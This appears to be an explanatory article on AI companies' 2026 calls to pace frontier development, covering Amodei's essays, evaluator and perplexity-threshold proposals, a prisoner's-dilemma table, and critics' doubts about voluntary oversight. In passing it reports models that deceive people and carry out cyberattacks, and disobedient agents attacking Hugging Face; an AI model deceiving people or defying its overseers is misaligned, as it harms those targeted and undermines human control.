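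In 2024, only about 110 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047. Concern has probably grown since then, but the new statement also asked less of the companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped write the statement, so employees who signed it weren't necessarily defying their bosses.

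| Published | What the signatories asked for | What AI companies had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research on making AI safe and beneficial | Nothing |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models | Six months of progress |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nothing specific |
| July 2026 | American support for developing ways to slow AI research | Nothing yet |

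The statements that united the most companies were the ones that asked them to give up least.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went further, saying that companies had to slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when AI was too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous systems, and compared research on those early systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

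He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of disobedient agents could do. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

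Altman also promised to let in evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What kind of agreement would work?

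Axios calls the companies' problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if all slowed down but none can risk slowing down alone. That may be right, depending on what the companies want. The table gives invented scores for one company facing a single rival.

| What happens | If winning matters most | If safety matters most |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
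| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A company that cares most about winning does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty for racing would change the company's choice. A company that cares most about safety prefers to slow down as long as its rival does too, so it would keep an agreement voluntarily if it could check that its rival was keeping it.

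Amodei's evaluators would help with checking but couldn't punish anyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks similar supervision works in banking only because governments require it and can impose large fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent if they sat beside much better-paid Anthropic staff and could apply for the same jobs.

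METR's November report on Anthropic supports some of his doubts. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how it split its computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer. That split is one of the first things an outsider would need to know to judge whether the company was giving safety enough time to catch up.

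Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a limit that might be easier to check. On 22 November he proposed that companies agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and N is the number of pieces. If the model gives the right piece a 10% chance each time, its perplexity is 10. If it gives 20%, its perplexity is 5. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit would stop companies from going below some number.

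Companies could all run the same test, but they would have to agree on the text and on how to divide it into pieces. Later training could also make a model much better at hacking or AI research while hardly changing its perplexity, which may be why Pachocki wanted other measurements too. He didn't say what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman backed the idea.

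### Companies against governments?

Alberto describes the new division as a "fearful industry" facing "fearless governments". Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion because, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to restrict its access to advanced chips.

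This description is partly right, but neither side is united. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a collective slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Governments did show some concern. By the end of September, America and China had agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on safety controls. The Democrats won control of Congress in November. Some members want a dedicated Senate committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence.

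Companies have also worked against rules like the ones their leaders call for. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported in September. It would therefore be misleading to say that the companies are begging for regulation and politicians are refusing it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause but proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* in the conservative magazine National Review, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

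Some of the least favorable responses to the slowdown proposed by Anthropic's CEO came from people who share his fears. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his proposed speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If that were the only delay, a company could still produce four to six generations of AI a year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

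Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project feared that the proposals would lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", letting companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Gebru and Karpf say much the same about voluntary oversight. Kahn writes that many people in AI safety now see Anthropic as reckless. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by trying to lead the field, encourages other companies to race, even if it also encourages them to be more careful.

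Critics who fear extinction and critics who think superintelligence is a fantasy increasingly agree that AI companies shouldn't supervise themselves. Both groups could support compulsory audits and incident reports, though they would still disagree about many details of a law. Westover and Sheffield want to stop dangerous development, while Gebru wants courts to hold companies liable for harm their products already cause.

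Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested a test in which Congress would write the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic would say publicly whether it supports it.
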